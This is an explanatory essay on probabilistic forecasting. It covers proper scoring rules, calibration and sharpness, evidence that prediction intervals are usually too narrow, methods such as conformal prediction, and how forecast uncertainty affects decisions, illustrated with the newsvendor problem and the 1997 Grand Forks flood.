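The forecaster who states 40 to 160 is almost never wrong but has the worst expected score. Raising the upper end of an interval by one unit always adds one point for width, and it saves 20 points whenever demand turns out higher still. This is worthwhile as long as demand has more than a one in twenty chance of exceeding the upper end. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the correct interval, which leaves out 5% on each side, has the best expected score whatever the shape of the distribution.

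Better information improves the score further. A forecaster who learned enough to halve the standard deviation could typically state an interval about 33 units wide and expect a score of 41.3. However, only an average over many forecasts shows which forecaster is better, because a worse interval can beat the correct one on a single occasion. If demand is 140, the widest interval gets the best score, 120, compared with about 208 for the correct one and 440 for the narrowest.

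Reporting coverage and average width separately can make a worse set of intervals look better. Gneiting and Raftery show this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a series that is much harder to predict at some times than at others. The correct 95% intervals contained 95.01% of outcomes and had an average width of 4.00. A rival set, designed to be as narrow as possible on average, contained 94.98% and had an average width of 3.79. The rival set was narrower on average because its intervals shrank to a single point when the series was hardest to predict, which is when a user most needs them. Its interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55 for the correct intervals (lower is better). "Maximise sharpness subject to calibration" is therefore poor advice if calibration means only that the overall coverage is right.

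### Scoring quantiles and whole distributions

The pinball loss is a proper score for a single quantile. If the forecaster gives q as the τ-quantile, the loss is τ(y − q) when the outcome y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. Suppose the forecast of the 95% quantile is 133. The loss is 9.5 if demand is 143, but 0.5 if demand is 123. Because of this asymmetry, a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by choosing the value they think demand has a 5% chance of exceeding. The Winkler score for a 90% interval is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for its two ends. Entrants in two energy forecasting competitions, in 2014 and 2017, had to forecast all 99 percentiles and were scored on the average pinball loss over them.

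The continuous ranked probability score evaluates the whole forecast distribution. For any threshold, such as 110 units, the distribution gives a probability that demand will be at or below it, and the Brier formula scores that probability once demand is known. The continuous ranked probability score is the integral of these scores over all possible thresholds. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error, so a user can compare the two kinds of forecast directly. In the demand example, a forecaster who says only "100" averages 16.0 units, while one who states the full, correct distribution averages 11.3.

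Gneiting and colleagues applied these tools to 5,136 forecasts of wind speed, made two hours ahead for a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. A standard method that used only the site's own records produced 90% intervals with a coverage of 90.4%. A newer method, which also used readings from two nearby weather towers and adjusted for the type of weather, had a coverage of 88.4%, slightly further from the 90% target. But its intervals were about a fifth narrower, at 5.31 metres per second against 6.55, and its continuous ranked probability score was better in all seven months, averaging 0.97 against 1.12. The standard method's percentiles also formed a hump, despite its nearly perfect coverage. Gneiting and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of probabilistic forecasts had concentrated on calibration, and their main recommendation is to assess sharpness as well.

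### How a proper score can go with poor calibration

Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026), in *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, argue that proper scores often favour sharpness at the expense of calibration and so lead to overconfident forecasts. They used a neural network to produce a set of point forecasts of hourly European electricity prices a day ahead, then trained a second model to turn these into quantiles by minimising the pinball loss. The results still showed bias or overconfidence, and stated probabilities differed from observed ones by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

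This does not contradict the proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score. The proof compares the expected score of the true probabilities with that of every other possible report. A computer model, however, learns from a limited set of past outcomes and may be unable to represent the true probabilities.

The limited data matter most for very flexible models. Such a model could memorise its training data and set every quantile for each past hour equal to the price that occurred. Its pinball loss on those data would be zero, the lowest possible, but its intervals would have no width and would be useless for tomorrow's prices. More generally, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that for any set of quantile forecasts that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, another set has a lower pinball loss on the same data but worse calibration.

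Testing the model on new data does not fully solve the problem. In a simulation by Chung and colleagues, the pinball loss on test data kept falling during training while calibration on those data got worse. The model's final distributions were narrower than the true noise. This can happen because a score that combines calibration with another quality can improve even when calibration gets worse. The rain forecaster who states 75% and 25% has a better Brier score than the one who always states 50%, despite being less well calibrated. Only the true probabilities are sure to be best on both counts, and training a model that cannot reach them may produce a compromise between the two.

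Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, identify when the compromise is harmless. A model is close to calibrated exactly when no smooth adjustment of its stated probabilities would improve its proper score by much. Such an adjustment would therefore improve a badly calibrated model, and its user can often make one afterwards by correcting the stated probabilities against recent outcomes, as with the forecaster whose 70% meant 40%.

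The electricity experiment offers little support for abandoning proper scores. Lettner and colleagues also tried a training objective from Chung and colleagues that targets calibration directly. It did worse, raising the average gap between stated and observed probabilities from 0.107 to 0.273 and the continuous ranked probability score from 16.87 to 21.74. The two objectives were used to train different kinds of model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. Lettner and colleagues also suggest that the alternative may suit electricity prices badly, since prices depend on earlier prices and shift with the seasons. The results do show that a forecaster who has minimised a proper score still has to check calibration separately.

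### How much a track record can show

A single outcome is evidence about a probability forecast, although the sceptics are right that it cannot refute one unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives a storm a 30% chance of hitting and another gives it 60%. If it hits, the second forecaster gave twice as much probability to what happened. If it misses, the first forecaster did better, by a ratio of 70 to 40. Suppose they disagree in the same way about twenty separate storms, and twelve of them hit. Multiplying the ratios shows that this record is about 47 times as probable on the second forecaster's figures as on the first's. Gneiting and Raftery note that the logarithm of this ratio is exactly the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores. A proper score can therefore measure how strongly the outcomes favour one forecaster over another.

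Forecasters' scores are comparable only if they forecast the same events, because some events are easier to forecast than others. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who always states 2% has a Brier score of about 0.02. An excellent forecaster in a place with changeable weather will have a much higher, and therefore worse, score. Meteorologists often adjust for this by measuring a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency, as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these adjusted scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper. For the adjusted Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

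Good calibration on average can also hide failures in particular groups. Suppose a shop's 90% intervals contain the day's sales on every weekday but on only 65% of weekend days. Coverage over the whole week is exactly 90%, yet sales will often fall outside the interval at weekends, which may be when the shop sells most. Gneiting and colleagues give a more extreme example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a head forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are always too low, and the third's are always too wide. Every forecast is flawed, but together the students' 90% intervals contain 89.5% of outcomes.

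Checking calibration separately within groups, such as weekends, holidays or each student's forecasts, can reveal problems that an overall check misses, including vagueness. Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and no others. A forecaster who always states a 50% chance of rain is then calibrated over the year but not over the odd-numbered days. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that a forecaster who is calibrated, in a strong enough sense, within many such subsets must be close to ideal.

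There is never enough data to check calibration in every subset of cases. The strictest standard, which Chung and colleagues call individual calibration, requires the stated quantiles to be correct for every case. They note that a finite dataset usually cannot verify this without further assumptions. Calibration is hard to check even in larger groups of cases. If a shop has records for only twenty holidays, accurate 90% intervals will contain sixteen or fewer of the outcomes about 13% of the time. A manager who checks enough small groups will therefore find some that look badly calibrated by chance.

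A good record may also stop being a guide when conditions change. Foster and Hart's method of correcting forecasts works for any sequence of outcomes, including one that changes without warning, but its guarantee covers only the long-run average, not the first forecasts after a change. A firm that forecasts sales of thousands of products every day can detect the change and correct for it within weeks, while a finance ministry that makes one growth forecast a year may need decades.

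Forecasts of rare events are the hardest to check. Suppose an engineer gives a town a 1% chance of a serious flood each year, when the true chance is 2%. The town should expect two floods in a hundred years, but there is about a 40% chance that it will have one or none, and then 1% would look right or even too high. The Brier score would barely reveal the error, because forecasting 1% instead of 2% worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. Forecasters can pool records from many towns if the towns are similar enough and do not all flood in the same storms. Besher and colleagues list rare extremes among the unsolved problems in probabilistic forecasting. The second premise is therefore much better supported for tomorrow's rain or next week's sales than for a flood that comes once a century.

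## Why prediction intervals are usually too narrow

When forecasters compare their prediction intervals with what happened, they usually find that more outcomes fell outside the intervals than the stated probability implies. The third premise, that current estimates of uncertainty tend to be too low, generalises from this. Most of the evidence supports it, both for statistical models and for people who set intervals by judgement, although some recent methods have largely fixed the problem.

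### Three causes in statistical models

Forecasters usually compute a prediction interval from a single fitted model. Makridakis and colleagues give three reasons why such intervals are too narrow: forecasters treat the model as correct, treat its parameters as known, and assume that its errors follow a normal distribution.

Doubt about the settings, or parameter uncertainty, is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a firm has ten months of sales figures, which vary independently around a constant average according to a normal curve. From the ten figures it estimates the average, m, and the standard deviation, s, and it states m ± 1.96s as its 95% interval for next month. That would be right if m and s were the true values. But the average of ten months has an error of its own, with a tenth of the variance of a single month's sales. Adding this to next month's random variation makes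 the standard deviation of the forecast error √(1 + 1/10), or about 1.05, times that of sales. The firm also has to use s in place of the true standard deviation. To allow for this, statisticians replace the normal curve with Student's t distribution, which for ten observations raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26. The correct interval is therefore

m ± 2.26 × s × √(1 + 1/10), or about m ± 2.37s.

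The firm's 95% interval covers next month's sales only about 90.6% of the time, so it misses almost twice as often as stated. If past sales have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 20, the firm should report 453–547 instead of 461–539.

The effect of parameter uncertainty depends on the number of observations per estimated parameter as well as the length of the record. With a hundred months of data, m ± 1.96s would cover about 94.6% of new values. If the firm has 36 months of data and estimates a separate average for each calendar month, each average rests on three figures, and an interval of ±1.96s covers about 90% of new values.

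Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model describes the process, and Makridakis and colleagues think it is probably the biggest of the three causes. Suppose the firm is forecasting sales a year ahead. One model assumes a constant level and forecasts 500, while another extends a recent upward trend and forecasts 560. Both fit past sales equally well and have a standard deviation of 20. If the firm picks the first model, it reports a 95% interval of 461–539. But if the two models are equally likely to be right, sales have only a 55% chance of landing in that range.

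When errors have fat tails, assuming they are normal can make a 99% interval too narrow even if the 95% interval is wide enough. The assumption is therefore most dangerous for people who care about rare outcomes. For example, suppose errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the forecaster knows their standard deviation. The normal 95% interval then contains 95.7% of them, slightly more than it should, but the 99% interval contains only 97.9%, so it misses twice as often as stated.

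### Coverage in the forecasting competitions

Prediction intervals can look accurate on past data and still be too narrow for new data. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* compared how intervals performed on past and new data, using the 1,001 series of the first Makridakis competition. When models were fitted to past data, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share. When the models were used to forecast, the share was much higher for the great majority of series, methods and forecast horizons.

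The firm with three years of data estimates twelve averages from 36 figures. Each average is pulled towards the figures used to calculate it, so the errors on past data are smaller than the true random variation, and their standard deviation is about 18% too low. If the firm multiplies this standard deviation by 1.96 without correcting it, the interval will be too narrow, containing about 95% of the past figures but only about 82% of new ones.

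Makridakis and colleagues ran two families of models, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, on the data from the first and third competitions (M1 and M3), and found coverage as low as 76.8%. Exponential smoothing forecasts from an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight. ARIMA models predict each value from earlier values and earlier errors. The software selected a model for each series automatically. ARIMA did particularly poorly, and coverage was lower on the M1 data than on the M3 data.

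Neither competition had scored forecasters on their uncertainty. *The M4 Competition* (2020) reports that the fourth, M4, was the first to do so and covered 100,000 series and 61 methods. The two methods with the most accurate point forecasts also specified their 95% intervals correctly. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* describes these as the first methods known to the organisers that did not considerably underestimate uncertainty.

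Accounts differ on how FFORMA, the runner-up in the M4 competition, produced its intervals. Makridakis and colleagues report that it combined the intervals of its component methods, with weights designed to give appropriate coverage while taking length into account. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2019) instead describes a plain average of the 95% bounds from three methods: one that repeated the last value, one that repeated the value from the same season a year earlier, and Theta, a simple method that had won the M3 competition. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), written by the method's designers, describes training weights to minimise the average forecasting loss, which doesn't settle the disagreement. Fotios Petropoulos co-wrote both conflicting accounts. Both could be correct if one describes the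 competition entry and the other a later version, such as the one that reached 94.5% coverage on the M1 and M3 data. Wang and colleagues are more specific about the entry itself, and if they are right, a plain average of three simple methods' bounds was enough to correct most of the usual narrowness.

The fifth competition, M5, had a separate contest for uncertainty, described in *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021). Entrants forecast nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, from individual products up to totals for the whole dataset. The quantiles gave a median and four intervals, with stated probabilities of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99%. As *Choice under uncertainty* reported, the intervals in this competition had the required coverage. Retail sales are a favourable case, because thousands of related products give a forecaster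 far more evidence about typical errors than one short series does.

More sophisticated methods can still do badly. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, 2026) tested a neural network called DeepNPTS on the six datasets its developers had used to introduce it, including electricity use, exchange rates and road traffic. Across 380 stretches of future data, the network's 95% intervals contained 66% of outcomes on average. The misses were clustered, and in the worst tenth of the stretches the intervals contained at most 3% of outcomes. A grid operator who relied on such a forecast would sometimes see nearly every outcome fall outside the intervals.

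Manokhin compared DeepNPTS with his own methods, and his results do not show that neural networks in general are overconfident. One of his methods, which involves no training, reached 89% coverage, but another reached only 70%. The simplest competing method, which samples from past values and gives recent ones more weight, reached 95% but had the worst average rank by the continuous ranked probability score. Adler and colleagues found no systematic overconfidence in the five large pre-trained models they tested. The third premise is therefore well supported for standard models with textbook intervals, but much less so for the best current methods.

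### Overprecision in people's own intervals

People who set intervals by judgement often do worse than the standard models. Psychologists call their error overprecision, which Soll, Palley and colleagues define in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* as putting more probability around a favoured answer than one's accuracy justifies. They note that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time.

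Much of the early evidence that people's intervals are too narrow came from students in laboratories, but Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, studied senior financial executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies. In 40 quarterly surveys between June 2001 and March 2011, the executives gave their expected return of the S&P 500 share index over the next year, along with a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% interval, but across 13,346 forecasts, only 36.3% of these intervals contained the actual return (one passage in the paper gives 36.6%).

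The executives' average interval ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points. The middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives' intervals were wider than that. Their point forecasts had no significant relation to the returns that followed, so they don't appear to have had the foresight that would justify intervals narrower than history suggests.

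All the executives who answered in a given quarter faced the same market, and the one-year periods overlapped, so the survey provides far fewer than 13,346 independent tests. Ben-David and colleagues allow for the overlap with a standard error of 7.8 points, which still leaves coverage more than five standard errors below 80%. Coverage was only 59.1% even in the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006, so the financial crisis does not explain the shortfall. To test whether poor numeracy was to blame, the researchers asked how many years a dollar that doubles annually takes to reach a million. Just over half of the executives answered within a year of the correct figure, 20, and the size of the error had no significant relation to overprecision. Usually only 5% to 8% of those invited answered, but a check on company characteristics found no evidence that overprecise executives were more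 likely to reply.

Later studies found the same pattern. Ben-David and colleagues cite a replication by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki in which Japanese chief executives' 80% intervals contained the outcome 36.3% of the time, which happens to match the American figure. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added 24 American surveys from late 2011 to 2017. Coverage in these surveys was only 24.0%, which lowered coverage for the whole period to 31.5%. The executives' average point forecast was about 5.0%, the same as the average return, so their mistake was in judging how widely returns would vary.

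The Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports average bounds of −2.2% and 14.2% for the survey's mid-2026 round. That interval is 16.4 points wide, only slightly wider than in the original study and well under half the historical range.

Experience only partly corrects intervals that are too narrow. Boutros and colleagues tracked how executives who forecast returns repeatedly changed their intervals after a miss. On average, those who missed widened their next interval by about 2 points, from a starting width of 12.3. They widened it by 3 points after a first miss, but by the ninth they no longer widened it. The executives who were most overprecise at the start also adjusted least. Boutros and colleagues point out that a rational learner with too much initial confidence would behave this way, because someone who is sure that returns vary little treats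 each surprise as a fluke.

Professional economists get regular feedback too. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but were right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two times in three.

### Averaging over settings and models

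Forecasters can correct for parameter uncertainty by averaging over the parameters' possible values. They draw many sets of values, favouring those that fit the data better, and simulate the next outcome from each set. They then pool the results and read the 95% interval from the pool. For the firm with ten months of sales, this gives the correct interval of m ± 2.37s, provided the forecaster makes the standard assumption of no prior knowledge about the average or the spread.

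The same procedure works for models. The forecaster weights each model, draws outcomes from each in proportion to its weight, and pools them. In the example with forecasts of 500 and 560, the pooled distribution has a 95% interval of 467–593. This interval is wider than either model's own because it includes the disagreement between them.

How the forecaster combines the models matters a great deal, as the table shows for two equally likely models.

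| Interval | Range | Width | Probability of containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the constant-level model alone | 461–539 | 78 | 55% |
| Average of the two models' bounds | 491–569 | 78 | 68% |
| From the pooled distribution | 467–593 | 126 | 95% |
| Lowest lower bound to highest upper bound | 461–599 | 138 | 97.5% |

Averaging the bounds centres the interval better but leaves it as narrow as before. If FFORMA's entry did average its bounds, the averaging probably worked because some of the component methods were crude. A method that just repeats the last value makes large errors and so has wide intervals, which would widen the average.

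Wang and colleagues propose a more selective way to combine methods. They measure 42 features of each series, such as its trend and seasonality, and use them to predict which methods will have good interval scores on it. They then drop the weaker methods and weight the rest. After training on 80,000 simulated series, their approach outperformed a range of standard methods on 95,000 series from M4. They caution that their results are not strictly comparable with those of the original entrants, who did not have the test data.

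Averaging several models accounts only for the possibilities those models include. If sales might collapse because a competitor opens nearby, and none of the models allows for that, the pooled interval will also be too narrow.

### Setting the width from past forecast errors

Forecasters can measure the total error instead of listing its sources. They go back to an earlier date, fit the model using only the data available then, forecast the next month and record the error (actual minus forecast). Then they move forward a month and repeat. If 2.5% of the errors are below −45 units and 2.5% are above +60, the 95% interval around a point forecast of 500 is 455–560. These out-of-sample errors include the effects of a wrong model and badly estimated settings, and the method doesn't require them to follow a normal curve.

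*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of turning past errors into forecast distributions, using three standard forecasting models and 14,407 monthly series from M4. Averaged over forecasts from one to twelve months ahead, every version improved on the models' usual normal distributions, by up to 4.6% on the continuous ranked probability score. But errors on the data used to fit the model worked better than out-of-sample errors in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method.

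Zaborowski and colleagues first rescaled the fitting errors to allow for the estimated settings and the distance ahead, so this result does not support using raw fitting errors. Out-of-sample errors require the forecaster to hold back months that could have been used for fitting, and a short series may yield too few errors to show the shape of the distribution. The modest gain suggests that the usual intervals for these series were not disastrously wrong.

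Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, it has four steps.

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Forecast n other cases and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% interval, take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. State the new forecast plus or minus q.

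With 99 past errors, q is the 95th smallest. If it is 43 units and the forecast is 500, the interval is 457–543.

The guarantee assumes that the 99 past errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank in size from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, which puts the outcome inside the interval. The guarantee doesn't require normally distributed errors or a correct model. A bad model produces large errors and therefore wide intervals, but they still have the stated coverage. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors, because with fewer the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list.

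*Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (Qu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to averages of several models. Its intervals have the stated coverage even if every model in the average is wrong, a case that pooling the models' own distributions cannot handle.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for forecasts over time. If sales have become more erratic this year, the newest error is likely to be among the largest, and intervals based on calmer years will be too narrow. Errors may also come in runs, with one bad month following another. Manokhin writes that no conformal method gives an unconditional guarantee for a limited amount of time series data in general, but he cites recent proofs that the simple method stays approximately valid when dependence between observations is weak enough. The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases, so it does not rule out failures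 in particular groups, such as weekends.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does not assume exchangeability and adjusts its intervals as outcomes arrive. After a miss, it raises the coverage level used to compute the next interval, which tends to make that interval wider. After a hit, it lowers the level slightly. For 95% intervals, a miss changes the level 19 times as much as a hit, so the changes balance when one outcome in twenty falls outside its interval. This gives the right coverage in the long run even when conditions change, but does not guarantee it for any particular forecast.

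### Intervals that are too wide

Forecasters sometimes overstate uncertainty, for example when their model leaves out a real pattern and they count it as noise. R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* (2019) gives the example of ignoring seasonality, which raises the variance of the errors and widens the intervals. The shop in the earlier example would state ±39 units instead of ±31 if it ignored the day of the week.

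A deliberately cautious method can also make intervals too wide. Free Range Stats' *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* tested a conservative way of combining different models' intervals. The resulting 80% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes for seasonal series in the M3 competition and in a separate tourism competition. For non-seasonal series, both the 80% and 95% intervals were still too narrow.

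*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) used earlier studies to forecast the results of ManyBabies 1, a large replication project. Standard intervals based on the t distribution contained every result under all four forecasting models. The intervals were 6 to 10 times as wide as the average absolute error, compared with about 5 times for a 95% interval when errors are normal and centred on zero.

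Whether economists' intervals are too narrow depends on how far ahead they forecast. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Del Negro, 2024) finds that their stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors on average for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. Slashdot's summary of the research, published under the same title, reports that the problem starts earlier, with errors two to four times the stated uncertainty for forecasts two to four quarters ahead. It also reports that economists typically expected larger errors than they made for forecasts less than three months ahead. Doubling all their intervals would therefore make these near forecasts worse, even though it would improve the distant ones.

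Wider intervals may not raise coverage by much. *Predictive Credit* (2026) examined a prompted AI model's forecasts of machine-learning experiments. In one set of tests, the model's 80% intervals covered between 45.8% and 53.5% of outcomes. In another set, the intervals for accuracy roughly doubled in width, from 4.63 to 9.37 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. Much of the extra width must have gone to intervals that already contained the outcome, or that were centred too far from it to reach it even when widened.

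## Why decisions depend on more than the most likely outcome

A prediction interval that is too narrow does harm only if someone would have acted differently given the correct one. The fourth premise is that people often should act differently, because the best decision depends on a forecast's uncertainty as well as its central value. Two standard problems, how much stock to order and when to pay for protection, are simple enough that we can work out exactly when the width of the forecast distribution matters.

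### How much to order

Suppose a shop buys wall calendars for $1 each, sells them for $10 and throws away any left in January. Each unsold calendar costs the shop $1, while each sale it misses by running out costs it $9 in lost profit. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. They write cu for the cost per unit of ordering too little and co for the cost per unit of ordering too much.

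To solve it, consider adding one more calendar to an order of q. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q. With probability 1 − F(q), demand exceeds q, the extra calendar sells, and the shop saves cu. With probability F(q), the calendar stays on the shelf and the shop loses co. The shop should keep adding calendars as long as cu × (1 − F(q)) is larger than co × F(q). The best order, q*, is the point at which the two are equal:

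F(q*) = cu / (cu + co)

For the calendars, the right-hand side is 9/10, so the shop should order the 90% quantile of its forecast distribution and accept a one-in-ten chance of running out.

Suppose demand follows a normal curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. The 90% quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 1,256. A shop that orders 1,256 will on average have about 266 calendars left over and turn away about 9.5 customers, at a cost of 266 × $1 + 9.5 × $9, or about $351. A shop that orders the mean will on average have 79.8 calendars left over and, because the curve is symmetrical, turn away the same number of customers, at a cost of 79.8 × $1 + 79.8 × $9, or about $798.

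Both figures are losses relative to a shop that knows demand in advance, which would earn $9,000 on average. Ordering the mean therefore earns about $8,202, and ordering the 90% quantile earns about $8,649. The 5% gain is worthwhile, but the shop can survive without it.

A planner who knows that demand is uncertain can still order the wrong amount by misjudging how uncertain it is. In the table, the true standard deviation is always 200, and only the planner's belief about it changes.

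| Standard deviation the planner believes | Order | Chance of running out | Cost the planner expects | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | $0 | $798 |
| 100 | 1,128 | 26% | $175 | $444 |
| 200 | 1,256 | 10% | $351 | $351 |
| 300 | 1,384 | 2.7% | $526 | $405 |
| 400 | 1,513 | 0.5% | $702 | $516 |

The planner who believes the figure of 100 pays $93 more than necessary, has budgeted $175 for a cost that will average $444, and will run out of calendars more than twice as often as planned. A firm that trusts the narrow intervals described in the previous section will have these same problems.

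Overstating uncertainty costs money too. A planner who doubles the true standard deviation pays $516, more than one who halves it, although understating costs more if the standard deviation is off by 100 units either way. So the rule doesn't justify padding a forecast to be safe. This is because the shop's cost is ten times the pinball loss for the 90% quantile, and the pinball loss is a proper score.

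The spread matters here because the two costs are unequal. If an unsold calendar and a missed sale each cost $5, the right-hand side of the rule is one half, and the shop should order 1,000 whatever the standard deviation. If the costs were reversed, as they might be for expensive fish with a thin profit margin, the best order would be the 10% quantile, 744. The same forecast distribution can therefore lead to an order of 744, 1,000 or 1,256, depending on the costs, and someone who knows only the mean can work out only the 1,000.

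The example also helps compare improving accuracy with stating uncertainty. Suppose better forecasting halves the true standard deviation to 100. A shop that still orders the mean then pays $399, more than the $351 that a shop with the old forecast pays if it orders the right quantile. A shop that does both pays $175. But if running short costs less than about seven times as much as having stock left over, halving the uncertainty saves more than ordering the right quantile. These results fit the weaker version of the thesis, that forecasters should both reduce uncertainty and report it, better than the strong one.

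### When to pay for protection

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting. A fruit grower can pay to heat an orchard tonight or take a chance on frost. Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss it would avoid and p the probability of frost. Without protection the expected loss is p × L, so the grower should protect when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule, and it applies to each calendar the shop considers stocking. The shop spends $1 to avoid missing a $10 sale, so it should stock every calendar that has more than a one in ten chance of selling.

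L is the loss that protection avoids, which may be less than the whole damage. If heaters save only half the crop, L halves, and the probability of frost must be twice as high for the heaters to be worth using. The rule also treats a large, rare loss as equal to many small ones. If one bad frost would bankrupt a grower, that grower has reason to protect the crop even when the probability is below C/L.

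Forecasters sometimes give a yes or no instead of a probability, reasoning that users have to decide yes or no anyway. Suppose three growers each stand to lose $1,000 to frost, but protection costs them $50, $300 and $700 respectively. They should protect when the chance of frost is above 5%, 30% and 70% respectively. The chance is 20% on the first night and 60% on the second. One forecaster announces frost whenever the chance is above 50%, and a more cautious one whenever it is above 5%. A third states the probability, so each grower can use their own threshold.

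| Grower's cost of protection | Expected cost, frost announced above 50% | Expected cost, frost announced above 5% | Expected cost, probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $250 | $100 | $100 |
| $300 | $500 | $600 | $500 |
| $700 | $900 | $1,400 | $800 |
| All three | $1,650 | $2,100 | $1,400 |

The first forecaster leaves the grower whose protection is cheap exposed on the 20% night. The cautious one leads the other two to pay for heating that isn't worth the cost to them. No single cut-off suits all three growers. Anyone who turns a probability into a yes or no has to pick one, and the right choice depends on costs only the grower knows.

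Some users do not need the probability. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) reports that some road agencies prefer a forecast without probabilities, because ice is so dangerous that they treat the roads if there is any chance of precipitation. Their C/L is close to zero, so any probability large enough to report exceeds it. The council also warns that extra information can delay action when time is short and the stakes are high. Neither point justifies leaving the probability out of a forecast that serves many users, since a road agency can still act on a stated 20% chance, but a grower who needs that number cannot work it out from a yes-or-no forecast.

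### The Red River flood at Grand Forks

In the spring of 1997, the city of Grand Forks, North Dakota, had to decide how high a Red River flood to prepare for. In late February, the US National Weather Service had issued an outlook that put the river's crest, or highest level, at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet with normal precipitation. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), city officials added a 3-foot buffer to the 49-foot figure and prepared for 52 feet.

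The levees began to give way on 18 April, and the river later crested at 54.35 feet. Nobody in the area died, but damage in the two cities came to about $3.6 billion. FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022) records that 90% of Grand Forks residents left and that the flood damaged 83% of the city's homes.

The outlook was more than 5 feet too low, which was an ordinary error. The National Research Council puts the error in earlier floods at about 10%, or 5 feet on a crest of this height. *Forecasting Methodology*, part of the National Weather Service's assessment after the flood, lists eleven earlier outlooks for East Grand Forks, which missed the crests that followed by an average of 3.2 feet. The Weather Service describes the higher of the two outlook figures as roughly a median, so in February the river had about an even chance of passing 49 feet, but the city needed to know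 the chance that it would pass 52 feet.

The simplest estimate comes from counting how often the river had exceeded the outlook by more than 3 feet. At East Grand Forks this had happened once in eleven years, in 1989, when the river rose 4.3 feet above the outlook. That suggests a chance of 9%, but one case in eleven is compatible with true chances from below 1% to about 40%. Adding the outlooks for Fargo and Wahpeton, two cities upstream, gives five cases in 31, or 16%. All five come from 1984 and 1989, so they are closer to two separate pieces of evidence than to five.

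Another way to estimate the chance of a crest above 52 feet is to draw a normal curve around 49 feet, using the typical size of past errors at East Grand Forks (a root mean square of about 4.5 feet). This gives 25%. That figure may be too high, because the two largest errors, of about 9 feet, were both in years when the river stayed lower than forecast. Chicago magazine reports that the statistician Nate Silver arrived at 35%, but for levees of 51 feet. A blog summary of Silver's book, *The Signal and the Noise*, gives the margin of error as 9 feet either way. Treated as a 90% interval, that margin implies about 29% for levees of 52 feet.

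| Basis of the estimate | Chance of a crest above 52 feet |
|---|---|
| Past outlooks for East Grand Forks, simple count | 9% |
| The same, with Fargo and Wahpeton | 16% |
| Normal curve with East Grand Forks errors | 25% |
| Silver's margin of error, applied to 52 feet | 29% |

The evidence available in February therefore supported a figure between one in eleven and one in three, and there was reason to lean towards the upper end. Forecasters first predict how much water will flow past a town and then convert the flow to a height, using a curve based on past measurements. Nobody had measured the river above its 1979 record, so the software extrapolated the curve beyond that point. The Weather Service attributes the error mainly to the river's complicated hydraulics, which its methods could not model well. The earlier crests had ranged from 26 to 46 feet, so nobody could tell from the errors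 in forecasting them how inaccurate the curve would be at 54 feet.

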